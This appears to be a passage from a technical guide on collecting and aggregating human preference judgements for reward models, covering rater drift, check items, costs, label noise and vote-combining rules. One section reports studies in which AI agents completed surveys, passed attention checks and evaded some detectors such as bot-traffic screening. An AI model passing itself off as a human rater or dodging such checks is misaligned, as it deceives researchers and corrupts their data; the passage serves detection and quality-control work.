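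If raters reversed 20% of their judgements after a day and 30% after a month, that would suggest that drift accounts for about 10 percentage points of the monthly rate. Drift also makes it harder to use repeat ratings to separate error from lasting disagreement between raters, because after a long gap some apparent errors may be real changes of mind.

The pattern of changes helps to identify the cause:

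- If second scores are lower on nearly every item, the rater has become harsher.
- If scores move in both directions with no average change, the rater is inconsistent.
- If most reversed choices now favour the shorter answer, the rater's criteria have probably changed.
- If reversals cluster late in a shift, fatigue is the likelier explanation.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5% to 8% of each rater's items be repeats, with at least 20 other items between the two showings and preferably in a different session. Repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. Repeats would cost far more for professional tasks that take an hour each to judge.

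They also say that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency reliably, which is too optimistic. If a rater's true self-agreement is 75%, their measured agreement over 20 repeats could easily fall anywhere from 56% to 94%. Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but not to detect drift in one person. Developers can detect drift across a whole team by pooling everyone's repeats.

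Repeats show that a rater has changed, but not whether the old or new judgement is closer to the intended standard. To find that out, developers need anchor items, a fixed set with agreed judgements that every rater rates at regular intervals. Anchors also link one period to the next, which the Rasch model requires. If raters score the same anchors half a point higher in June than in May, half a point of any rise in the chatbot's average score probably comes from the raters.

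Anchor pairs with an obvious winner won't reveal most changes in raters' criteria, so the set should include pairs in which each answer is better in a different way, such as an accurate but dull answer and a lively one with a small mistake. Developers should also replace some anchors from time to time, because raters may start to recognise them. When the guidelines change, raters can judge the anchors under both versions. The share of pairs whose winner changes gives a rough idea of how much of the older data still fits the new guidelines.

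### What is missing for reward models

It is hard to find a public study that follows the same raters through a long reward-model project and measures their drift. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticized early work on human preferences for not evaluating the reliability of the signal. Stiennon and colleagues did report agreement between raters, so the criticism was a little unfair to them, but it still largely holds for raters' agreement with themselves. Shvets (2026) also noted that researchers measure self-agreement far less often than agreement between people.

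The gap is hard to fill because most published data contains no repeat judgements. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and they usually leave out workload, breaks and what a rater had seen before. Publishing anonymous rater numbers, timestamps and guideline versions would take little effort and would at least let outsiders check whether raters' choices shifted during a project.

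## How are careless and machine-written judgements caught?

Ordinary quality control catches most raters who click at random. It works much less well against raters who ask a chatbot for the answer, because chatbots follow instructions, write plausible reasons and pass most attention checks. Raters who use them can look more reliable than raters who do the work themselves.

### One batch, step by step

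Suppose a developer wants judgements on 1,000 pairs of answers to requests for advice. Each judgement takes five minutes and raters earn $12 an hour, so one judgement per pair would cost $1,000. The table adds the usual checks, with three raters per pair and reviewers paid $50 an hour. The prices are illustrative.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification test: 60 candidates, 15 minutes each | People who lack the skill or ignore instructions | People who try hard only on the test | $180 |
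| Calibration round: the 30 who pass spend an hour on practice pairs | Different readings of the guidelines | Differences in values, and later drift | $360 |
| Check items: 5% extra judgements with known answers | Random clicking | Shallow effort, if the items are easy | $150 |
| Overlap: a second and third rater for every pair | One person's slips | Mistakes that most raters share | $2,000 |
| Timing records | Impossibly fast work | Slow carelessness | Almost nothing |
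| Written reasons: one minute each | Choices that nobody can justify | Reasons written by a chatbot | $600 |
| Adjudication: two reviewers, five minutes per split pair | Errors that at least one rater avoided | Errors that all three made | $3,300 |
| Audit: one reviewer rechecks 50 unanimous pairs | Errors that all three made | Rare problems | $210 |

Together these steps raise the cost from $1,000 to about $7,800, and hidden repeats to detect drift would add more. Adjudication costs the most because raters often disagree. If any two raters agree on 73% of pairs, three raters will split on about 40%. The audit is cheap but provides weak evidence. If the reviewer finds no errors in 50 pairs, the true error rate could still be about 6%.

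Qualification tests can exclude many people. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, had crowdworkers judge whether a news interviewer was paraphrasing a guest. Workers first took a 15-minute training in which they had to get each example right before continuing, and which included two comprehension checks and two attention checks. Only 49% of those who finished it passed. The team later examined the labels of ten workers and found that nine had labelled consistently well. Agreement was still low, with an alpha of 0.19 to 0.32, apparently because many items had more than one plausible answer. The team collected at least three judgements on most items and up to 15 where raters disagreed, which was a sensible use of its budget.

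Weak vetting of crowdworkers can cost more than testing them would. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid 41 crowdworkers to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several, then had to discard the work of 23. That raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The same number from local students cost $68.75. The paper also calculates that 100 correct examples cost less from crowdworkers ($59.82) than from students ($85.13), but this leaves out the pay of the discarded workers. Including it raises the crowdworkers' figure to about $136.

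Qualification tests and calibration both have limits, however. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task made about as many errors as language models did. The three psychiatrists still disagreed widely after 90 minutes of calibration.

### Why check items are hard to write

Check items need known answers, which open-ended tasks don't have, so developers tend to choose items on which nearly everyone agrees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective labelling, took its four test questions from examples with very high agreement. For chatbot answers, such an item would usually pair a good answer with an obviously broken one. A rater who always picks the longer or tidier answer could pass most of these without reading either.

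Screening raters with disputed items can exclude careful ones. If the "correct" choice is the majority's, and a careful rater agrees with the majority on 70% of close pairs, that rater has a 62% chance of failing a test of ten such pairs with a pass mark of eight. Someone who guesses has a 95% chance of failing, so the test removes most guessers, but it also removes most careful raters. Among careful raters, those with minority tastes fail most often. The remaining raters then agree with each other more, which looks like an improvement in quality.

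Developers can catch some careless judgements by planting a flaw in a good answer. They copy the answer, make one change, such as a dose ten times too high, and ask the rater which version is better. The rater has to read both, because length and layout are the same and taste hardly matters. But somebody with the right knowledge must write each item, and raters may learn to recognise near-identical pairs. These items also test only whether raters notice errors, not whether they can sensibly weigh a small error against a much clearer explanation.

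When a rater fails a check item, reviewing their other work is safer than dismissing them automatically.

### OSReward: 800 hours for 1,019 verdicts

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full account of quality control in *OSReward*, a benchmark for reward models that judge computer-using agents (AI systems that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen). The raters read a trajectory, the record of everything an agent saw, thought and did, and decided whether the agent had completed its task.

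1. Six computer-science graduate students first tried out the software themselves. Three of them then judged each of 1,128 trajectories independently and wrote down their reasoning.
2. If all three agreed, as they did 75% of the time, their verdict stood. Two senior reviewers examined each of the other 282 trajectories together and reached a decision by discussion, not by a vote.
3. The reviewers discarded 109 trajectories with quality problems instead of forcing a verdict, which left 1,019.
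4. To build a harder subset, the team re-examined 373 of these, kept 284 and corrected 18 verdicts that were simply wrong.

The written reasoning discouraged snap judgements and gave the reviewers something specific to assess. The whole process took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per final verdict.

The second review corrected 18 verdicts, about 5% of those it re-examined, that were still wrong after all the earlier steps. The re-examined cases were mostly difficult, so the error rate among the other 646 trajectories is probably lower, but those never had a second review.

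The reported agreement seems a little too high. The paper gives a "calibrated" alpha of 0.797, but pairs of raters agreed on a two-way verdict 83.3% of the time, which would put ordinary alpha at no more than about 0.67.

This procedure would be hard to copy for reward-model training data. At 47 minutes each, the 40,476 samples in HelpSteer3-Preference would have taken about 32,000 hours. Whether an agent completed a task is also a more factual question than which of two pieces of advice is better, so reviewers can settle more of the disagreements. For their own training data, Sun and colleagues instead had several AI judges label the trajectories and kept those on which the judges agreed.

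### How many raters use chatbots?

The best-known estimate, made by Veselovsky and colleagues in 2023 and now old, is that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) used language models to write summaries. Their later work found that up to 24% of workers did so even when asked not to, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025).

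Newer estimates of AI use by crowdworkers vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded participants' keystrokes. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted an answer to every open question. The study flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. All those flagged had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating offers little protection.

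The Prolific figure is only four people out of 50. The researchers flagged nobody in another group of 50 whom they had asked not to use AI, but the groups are too small to show that the request made a difference. Nobody on Prolific admitted to using AI, including the four who were flagged. The method would miss someone who photographed the screen and retyped a chatbot's reply.

On MTurk, Xu and Malkin also tried disabling copy and paste. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

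Speed may be a poor way to detect chatbot use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones, and 28 of those 44 cited unusually fast work as a sign. But the participants Xu and Malkin flagged were, if anything, slower, with a median of 607 seconds against 372 for everyone else (the difference was not statistically significant). Of the flagged participants, 67% answered a simple multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Leading chatbots answered it correctly, so the flagged participants were probably pasting the open questions into a chatbot and carelessly clicking through the rest. Comprehension questions therefore still catch some chatbot users.

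These studies measured chatbot use in written answers, not in choices between two chatbot replies. A choice takes one click and leaves no pasted text, so chatbot use among reward-model raters could be higher and would be harder to detect.

### Can AI agents pass the checks?

An AI agent can also do the whole job without a person and pass the attention checks. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, built a web survey and ran three small open models on it 600 times. All three passed every attention check embedded in the survey's text and image pages, partly because the page's code listed each question's type and permitted answers.

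Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine agents 40 times each in January and February 2026. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught them all:

- A hidden instruction in the page's code caught the five agents built on an open framework on every run, and none of the four closed commercial ones.
- Logging attempts to paste caught two of the commercial agents on every run, and none of the others.
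- Cloudflare, a widely used service for detecting automated traffic, caught none.

The agents differed from people most in their written answers. This is a good reason to collect written explanations from raters, even though training a reward model on such explanations didn't help in HelpSteer2-Preference. A reviewer should read many of one rater's explanations together. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points out that a full set of answers reveals patterns, such as variation in length, that no single answer shows.

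Cost won't deter people from using agents to answer surveys. The locally hosted agents cost only electricity to run, and one commercial model cost $0.04 per survey, while human participants had earned £0.75 for the same survey. Agents have also improved a great deal since early 2026.

AI agents' ability to pass checks doesn't mean that many of them are taking surveys. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 people through ten platforms. They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. Differences in quality between the platforms' human respondents were a problem several times larger. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reported much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants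 on seven platforms failed their AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people verified in person.

The gap may come from the tests, since a careless person or one using a chatbot might fail a test meant to detect agents. Gordon works at Prolific, which has a commercial interest in the answer. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's checker identified all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. This is a strong result, but the chatbots weren't trying to evade this particular checker.

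Checking at the start that a worker is human takes little time. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 managers solved a visual puzzle meant to stop bots, in about 11 seconds on average. But a person can solve the puzzle and then use a chatbot to write the judgements.

### How "human" labels come to copy a model

Random clicking weakens a preference in the data, but chatbot use can reverse it. If a share $f$ of judgements comes from a chatbot, the reward model learns from

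$$P = (1-f)\,P_{\text{human}} + f\,P_{\text{chatbot}}$$

Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers 45% of the time, a chatbot prefers it 90% of the time, and 30% of judgements come from the chatbot. The longer answer then wins 58.5% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, its score relative to the shorter answer rises from −0.20 to +0.34, so the policy learns to write longer answers that most people like less.

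Having several raters judge each pair gives limited protection. With three raters per pair and the same 30% rate of chatbot use, chatbot users will be in the majority on about 22% of pairs. They will also tend to agree with one another, even if they use different chatbots. In OSReward, the best AI judges agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.71 and often made the same mistakes, so a majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone.

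Hidden repeats can also mislead. Shvets found that language models reproduced their own labels of the Sumerian myths with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.85, far better than the human expert did, and proposed treating suspiciously stable labels as a sign of AI use. A comparison with one expert is too little evidence to accuse anyone, but it does suggest that a developer who keeps only the most self-consistent raters may be selecting for chatbot users.

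A chatbot's labels are sometimes as good as a crowdworker's, or better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 165 crowdworkers with language models on text-labelling tasks, and the models agreed better with human coders. A rater who secretly uses a chatbot might therefore improve the data on factual questions, but when the question is about preference, the developer pays for people's opinions and gets a model's, which it could have bought directly for much less. If the same raters also label the test set, the reward model will look accurate because the training and test labels both contain the same chatbot's preferences.

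### Failures at data suppliers

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September 2026, reported that multiple OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. According to Tech Times UK, they reviewed ChatGPT prompts and helped train the models. The firings show that the problem affects a leading laboratory's human data, but not how common it is. Shrinking time limits probably make it worse, and they drove one retail specialist to use chatbots.

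Audits for AI use can also punish honest people. Suppose 5% of 10,000 trainers use chatbots, and a test catches 80% of them but also flags 2.4% of the other trainers, the false-alarm rate in the study by Chen and colleagues. The test would flag 400 chatbot users and 228 innocent people, who would make up more than a third of those flagged.

Some failures begin at recruitment. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, an essay on a sociologist's own site, casilli.fr, says leaked internal documents showed that Scale AI's "expert" programmes hired many people without proper vetting. The essay openly criticises the industry, so it is weaker evidence than the documents themselves. Scale AI also supplied raters for the HelpSteer datasets, but the essay gives no reason to think those raters were unqualified. Buyers can reduce the risk by testing specialists themselves instead of relying on the supplier's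 description.

### When AI help is allowed

Some developers let raters use AI openly, usually to find errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it reported fewer of these than the model alone and caught about as many real bugs.

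Help from a language model is riskier when a task has no correct answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, crowdworkers saw a model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. They worked no faster but felt more confident, and they often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall mix of labels. Language models then scored better against those labels. Openly giving workers suggestions can therefore cause the same circularity as secret chatbot use.

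Velutharambath and colleagues sorted 127 free-text responses into themes by hand and had a language model do the same task separately. The model's list added two themes to the researchers' 26. The order of work probably matters, because the researchers had already formed their own view and the model could add to it without influencing it.

The largest documented use of AI help is SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million preference pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered mostly from public datasets. The first stage combined people and models over eight rounds:

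1. A language model described each pair, including what a good answer would need, and wrote guidelines for judging it.
2. Human annotators corrected those descriptions for a small "gold" set and chose the better answers. They could consult search engines and chatbots but could not rely on a chatbot entirely.
3. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set, with similar gold examples in front of them.
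4. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for new pairs resembling those it got wrong.

The search in the last step retrieved more pairs where the reward model did worse. For each gold pair, let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice. The team retrieved eight similar pairs if $p$ was 0.5 or less, and otherwise $8(1-p)$, rounded up. For example, they retrieved three new pairs when $p$ was 0.73 and one when it was 0.99.

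This stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage used no human judgement. If the reward model confidently agreed with a pair's existing label, this stage kept the label without rechecking it. This is efficient but could preserve any mistake that the label and the reward model share.

The final reward models trained on 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Liu and colleagues report that human annotation and their strict protocol both contributed to the models' performance.

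It is harder to tell how far the gold labels reflect the annotators' own judgement. The annotators saw a model's description of a good answer before they judged, and could then ask a chatbot for its opinion. The paper still calls this "human annotation". That term is reasonable when annotators are checking a fact or running code, but less so when they are judging a matter of taste. The team could measure how much annotators defer to the guidance by giving some of them deliberately wrong guidance and comparing their choices with those of annotators who had no guidance.

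## How are conflicting judgements combined into one reward?

Suppose ten raters compare two answers to a question about losing weight. Six slightly prefer answer A because it is more direct. The other four think A's advice is harmful and much prefer B. The developer has to combine these ten judgements into one training signal, and the method can determine which answer the reward model scores higher.

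In the table, $d$ is A's score minus B's, and $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers A. A slight preference has strength 1 and a strong one has strength 3. The last column gives the value of $d$ that minimizes the loss.

| Rule | Training loss | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | $-\log\sigma(d)$ | A ahead, with no limit |
| Soft label | $-0.6\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\log\sigma(-d)$ | A ahead by 0.41 |
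| Margin for strength | $-0.6\log\sigma(d-1) - 0.4\log\sigma(-d-3)$ | A ahead by 0.40 |
| Loss multiplied by strength | $-0.6\log\sigma(d) - 1.2\log\sigma(-d)$ | B ahead by 0.69 |
| Average strength | $(d+0.6)^2$ | B ahead by 0.60 rating points |
| Rater weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ | $-0.6\,w_1\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\,w_2\log\sigma(-d)$ | Depends on the weights |

### Votes, soft labels and averages

With a majority vote, the developer records the response that most annotators preferred as the winner and trains on the pair like any other. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that this treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote.

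Majority voting also exaggerates preferences more as more raters judge each pair. If 60% of people prefer A, a single rater picks A 60% of the time, a majority of three picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68%. Over many similar pairs, the fitted reward gap grows from 0.41 to 0.61 and then 0.77, even though the share of people who prefer A is still 60%.

If six of ten annotators prefer one response to another, a soft label of 0.6 preserves that split, and the fitted gap between the two rewards is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Training on each of the ten choices as a separate example has the same effect.

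Training on soft labels doesn't require an accurate estimate of how raters split on every pair. One randomly chosen rater's vote gives the right loss on average, and the errors tend to cancel out over many similar pairs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating an even split to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 judgements, or $97 per pair at $1 each. They propose training mainly on pairs with large score gaps instead. But their calculation assumes that the recorded winner is always the more popular answer, which makes single votes look worse than they are.

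Zhang and colleagues found that training a Bradley–Terry reward model on every rater's vote did not improve its accuracy. On MultiPref, the model matched individual raters' choices 64.8% of the time, compared with 66.3% when it was trained on majority choices. On pairs where raters agreed, training on every vote also lowered the average probability the model assigned to the answer it scored higher, from 0.79 to 0.67.

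Averaging accounts for how strongly people feel, so the four raters who object to A outweigh the six who mildly like it. This assumes that a strength of 3 means the same thing to everyone. Raters who often use the ends of the scale have more influence than those who rarely do. The average of −0.6 also doesn't match the view of any of the ten raters.

### Strength of preference

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used a margin to teach its reward model how strongly annotators preferred the chosen answer. The loss subtracts the margin from the score gap before applying the usual formula, so the chosen answer needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. With a lead of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31, but a margin of 3 raises it to 2.13. The margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear winner but also pushed scores towards the extremes. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*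 (2025), the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because its benefit diminished with scale.

Margins are fairly arbitrary. The table uses 1 for a slight preference and 3 for a strong one, both values that Meta tried. A stays ahead with these margins, but lowering the slight-preference margin to 0 would put B ahead by 0.48.

The choice of multiplier matters just as much. If a strong preference counts more than 1.5 times as much as a slight one, B wins. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a multiplier of 3, which improved the RewardBench score, while a margin did not. A model trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on the preferences with the multiplied loss scored 93.7, higher than either method alone. These results don't show that 3 is a fair weight for a strong objection, because the team had already removed pairs with wide disagreement.

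Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the values from the data instead. Their model places cut-off points along the range of score gaps, so that a gap that falls between two cut-offs corresponds to "slightly better" and a larger gap to "better". It predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85% of the time, although that is a lenient test. Learned cut-offs remove some guesswork about how raters use the scale, but they don't determine how much a strong objection should count against several mild preferences.

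### How much do wrong labels matter?

Random errors shrink the gaps between scores long before they reverse the order. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, a true preference of $P$ becomes

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P)$$

When 30% of labels are flipped, a 73% preference for the better answer becomes 59%. The fitted reward gap falls from 1 to 0.37, but the better answer still scores higher.

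Reward model accuracy can look robust to wrong labels partly because guessing is right half the time. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and found that reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy. But a model with 65% accuracy would keep 77% of it even if it were reduced to guessing.

The gap between the rewards for the better and worse answers is more sensitive to wrong labels than accuracy is. Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong in a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% in one with 2 billion. With the KL penalty's β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the better answer's odds by 22,000 when the gap is 1, but by only about 42 when it is 0.37. A developer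 could lower β to compensate, but this would also amplify the reward model's mistakes.

Additional label noise harms the trained policy most when the labels are already close to random. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%.

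It is hard to know where a real dataset falls on this curve. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts noise at 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and 48% in a dataset built from Reddit votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 5% to 20% for most real cases. If nearly half the Reddit labels were errors, the dataset would be almost useless for training, so the 48% probably includes differences of opinion.

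With a known error rate, a developer can correct the loss:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{as labelled}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the loss on clean labels. But that holds only if $\varepsilon$ is correct, and real errors are more common on some pairs than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate chance of error for each pair.

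Another approach uses reward models to find suspicious labels. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons. On average, the models scored the rejected answer higher in about a quarter of the training pairs. In one such pair, the rater had apparently chosen "That's a tough one" over detailed advice on studying for a test. A model trained only on the 20% of pairs where the chosen answer scored lowest relative to the rejected one did worse than chance on new pairs. Flipping those labels improved its performance.

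*RLTHF* (2025) also flipped the 25% of labels in Anthropic's data that conflicted with a model's judgements, and the trained policy's win rate over its starting model rose from 51.0% to 55.7%. But when Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins in the same dataset, the reward signal nearly disappeared. The studies may have selected different pairs, since Wu describes the small-margin pairs as ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

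Some of the flipped labels may also have been correct. Anthropic's data combines judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, so a label that looks wrong by one standard may be right by the other.

### The Dawid–Skene method

Developers can also estimate which raters make the errors. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to do this for patient records, where the true response may be unavailable. If we knew the true labels, we could calculate each rater's accuracy, and if we knew each rater's accuracy, we could estimate the true labels. The method starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

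1. Guess the true label of every pair, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The full method estimates how often each rater gives each label when each possible label is true, so it can detect a rater who marks too many ties. Each round of estimation makes the observed judgements at least as probable as before, but the estimates may settle on a solution that isn't the best overall.

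Suppose a rater who is 90% accurate says A, while two who are 60% accurate say B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand and the raters make errors independently, step 3 gives

$$P(A) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.144}{0.180} = 0.8$$

A majority vote would have chosen B. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows that the method amounts to a weighted vote. In this example, a rater with accuracy $a$ has a weight of $\log(a/(1-a))$, which is 2.20 for the accurate rater and 0.41 for each of the others, so outvoting the accurate rater would take six of the less accurate ones. In the next round, this pair counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the accurate rater and 0.2 for each of the others.

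The method fails when the accurate rater and the majority hold different values. Suppose the accurate rater is a dietitian whose 90% accuracy comes from factual questions, and the choice between A and B depends on how blunt a chatbot should be about someone's weight. The formula still gives A an 80% chance of being right, but this question has no right answer, so the formula only gives the dietitian's values more weight than those of the two other raters.

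Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy can wrongly discredit a minority. Without known answers, "accuracy" means agreement with labels that the method itself estimates, usually starting from the majority's view. If seven raters value directness and three value caution, the three will look wrong whenever the two values conflict. If such pairs make up most of the data, the three raters' estimated accuracy may fall below 50%, which makes their weights negative, so their votes for B count as evidence for A. Raters who secretly use similar chatbots get too much weight, because they agree with each other and therefore look accurate.

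Including check items with known answers helps with factual questions. For questions of value, a developer would do better to record how raters split than to estimate who is right.

### Training that discounts unreliable judgements

Huang and colleagues use the Dawid–Skene loop to choose the winner of each pair, with "tie" as a third possible label. They drop the ties, then give each remaining pair a weight based on how far the raters agree, counting reliable raters more:

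$$\text{weight} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

$H$ measures how evenly the votes split, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even one, and $\lambda$ controls how much the weights differ. With $\lambda$ at 1 and equally reliable raters, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. The weight can't fall below 0.5, so a disputed pair keeps at least half the influence of a unanimous one.

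The team applied the weights to direct preference optimization (DPO) and to two similar methods, SimPO and IPO. The same weights could also multiply a reward model's Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows win rates against an older version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge.

| Data | Method | Llama-3-8B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No preference training | 36.9% | 74.4% |
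| MultiPref | DPO | 43.7%, 46.6% | 78.2%, 77.1% |
| MultiPref | SimPO | 36.1%, 37.6% | 82.8%, 85.2% |
| MultiPref | IPO | 51.9%, 53.1% | 81.3%, 80.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 35.0%, 36.7% | 74.8%, 76.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 6.1%, 26.1% | 56.7%, 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 40.0%, 41.8% | 76.4%, 78.5% |

Ten of the twelve results improved, usually by one to three percentage points, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. The largest gains came in SimPO runs that had gone badly wrong, and even with those gains the policies did worse than the models with no preference training.

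The gains may not come from knowing which raters are reliable. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the team treated judgements in the same position across records as if they came from one person, and the method still helped. The method also classed far more pairs as ties (29% of MultiPref, compared with 12% under ordinary voting), so it may work partly by removing close calls. Dropping the pairs that raters felt least sure about raised Llama's DPO score from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of the full method's gain.

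Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, also estimate reliability in a loop, but use the policy's own preferences as evidence. If the policy gives the recorded choice a probability $p$ and the rater's reliability is $\eta$, the probability that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

For a rater with a reliability of 0.9, $w$ is 0.77 if the policy assigns the rater's choice a probability of 27%, and 0.32 if it assigns 5%. The loss uses $w$ as a soft label, so a value below 0.5 trains the policy towards the answer the rater rejected. This method works with only one judgement per pair, but it can reinforce the policy's existing mistakes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail if the starting model is badly misaligned.

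On MultiPref, their method raised Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark with an AI judge, from 36.7% to 41.1%. Their largest length-adjusted gain was 7 points, for a Mistral model trained on AI-labelled data. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because it came from the settings that scored best on that same benchmark. Other settings gave gains of about 2 to 5 points. The standard correction for a known error rate brought no clear gain for Mistral and made Llama worse.

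### What one score hides

The ten raters' six-to-four split gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. Ten raters who saw little difference between the answers and each chose A 60% of the time would produce the same gap, so the reward doesn't distinguish a mild shared preference from a serious objection by 40% of raters. Even a gap this small can have a large effect on the policy, since with β at 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 58.

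*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. It proves that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. In a Borda election, a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other answers.

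The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. At the lowest loss, each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins:

$$\sum_b \sigma(\hat r_a - \hat r_b) = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

The paper adds a small penalty on large scores so that a solution always exists. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each rival, so the ranking by score must match the ranking by total wins.

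An extra answer can therefore change which of two others scores higher. Suppose the developer adds answer C, a rambling version of B that everyone likes less than B. Six raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

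B now scores about 0.3 higher than A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The six who prefer A could reverse this by pretending to like C more than B. A would then average 60%, C 50% and B 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport this way. Paid raters probably have little reason to care which answer wins, but members of the public who rate a chatbot's political answers might.

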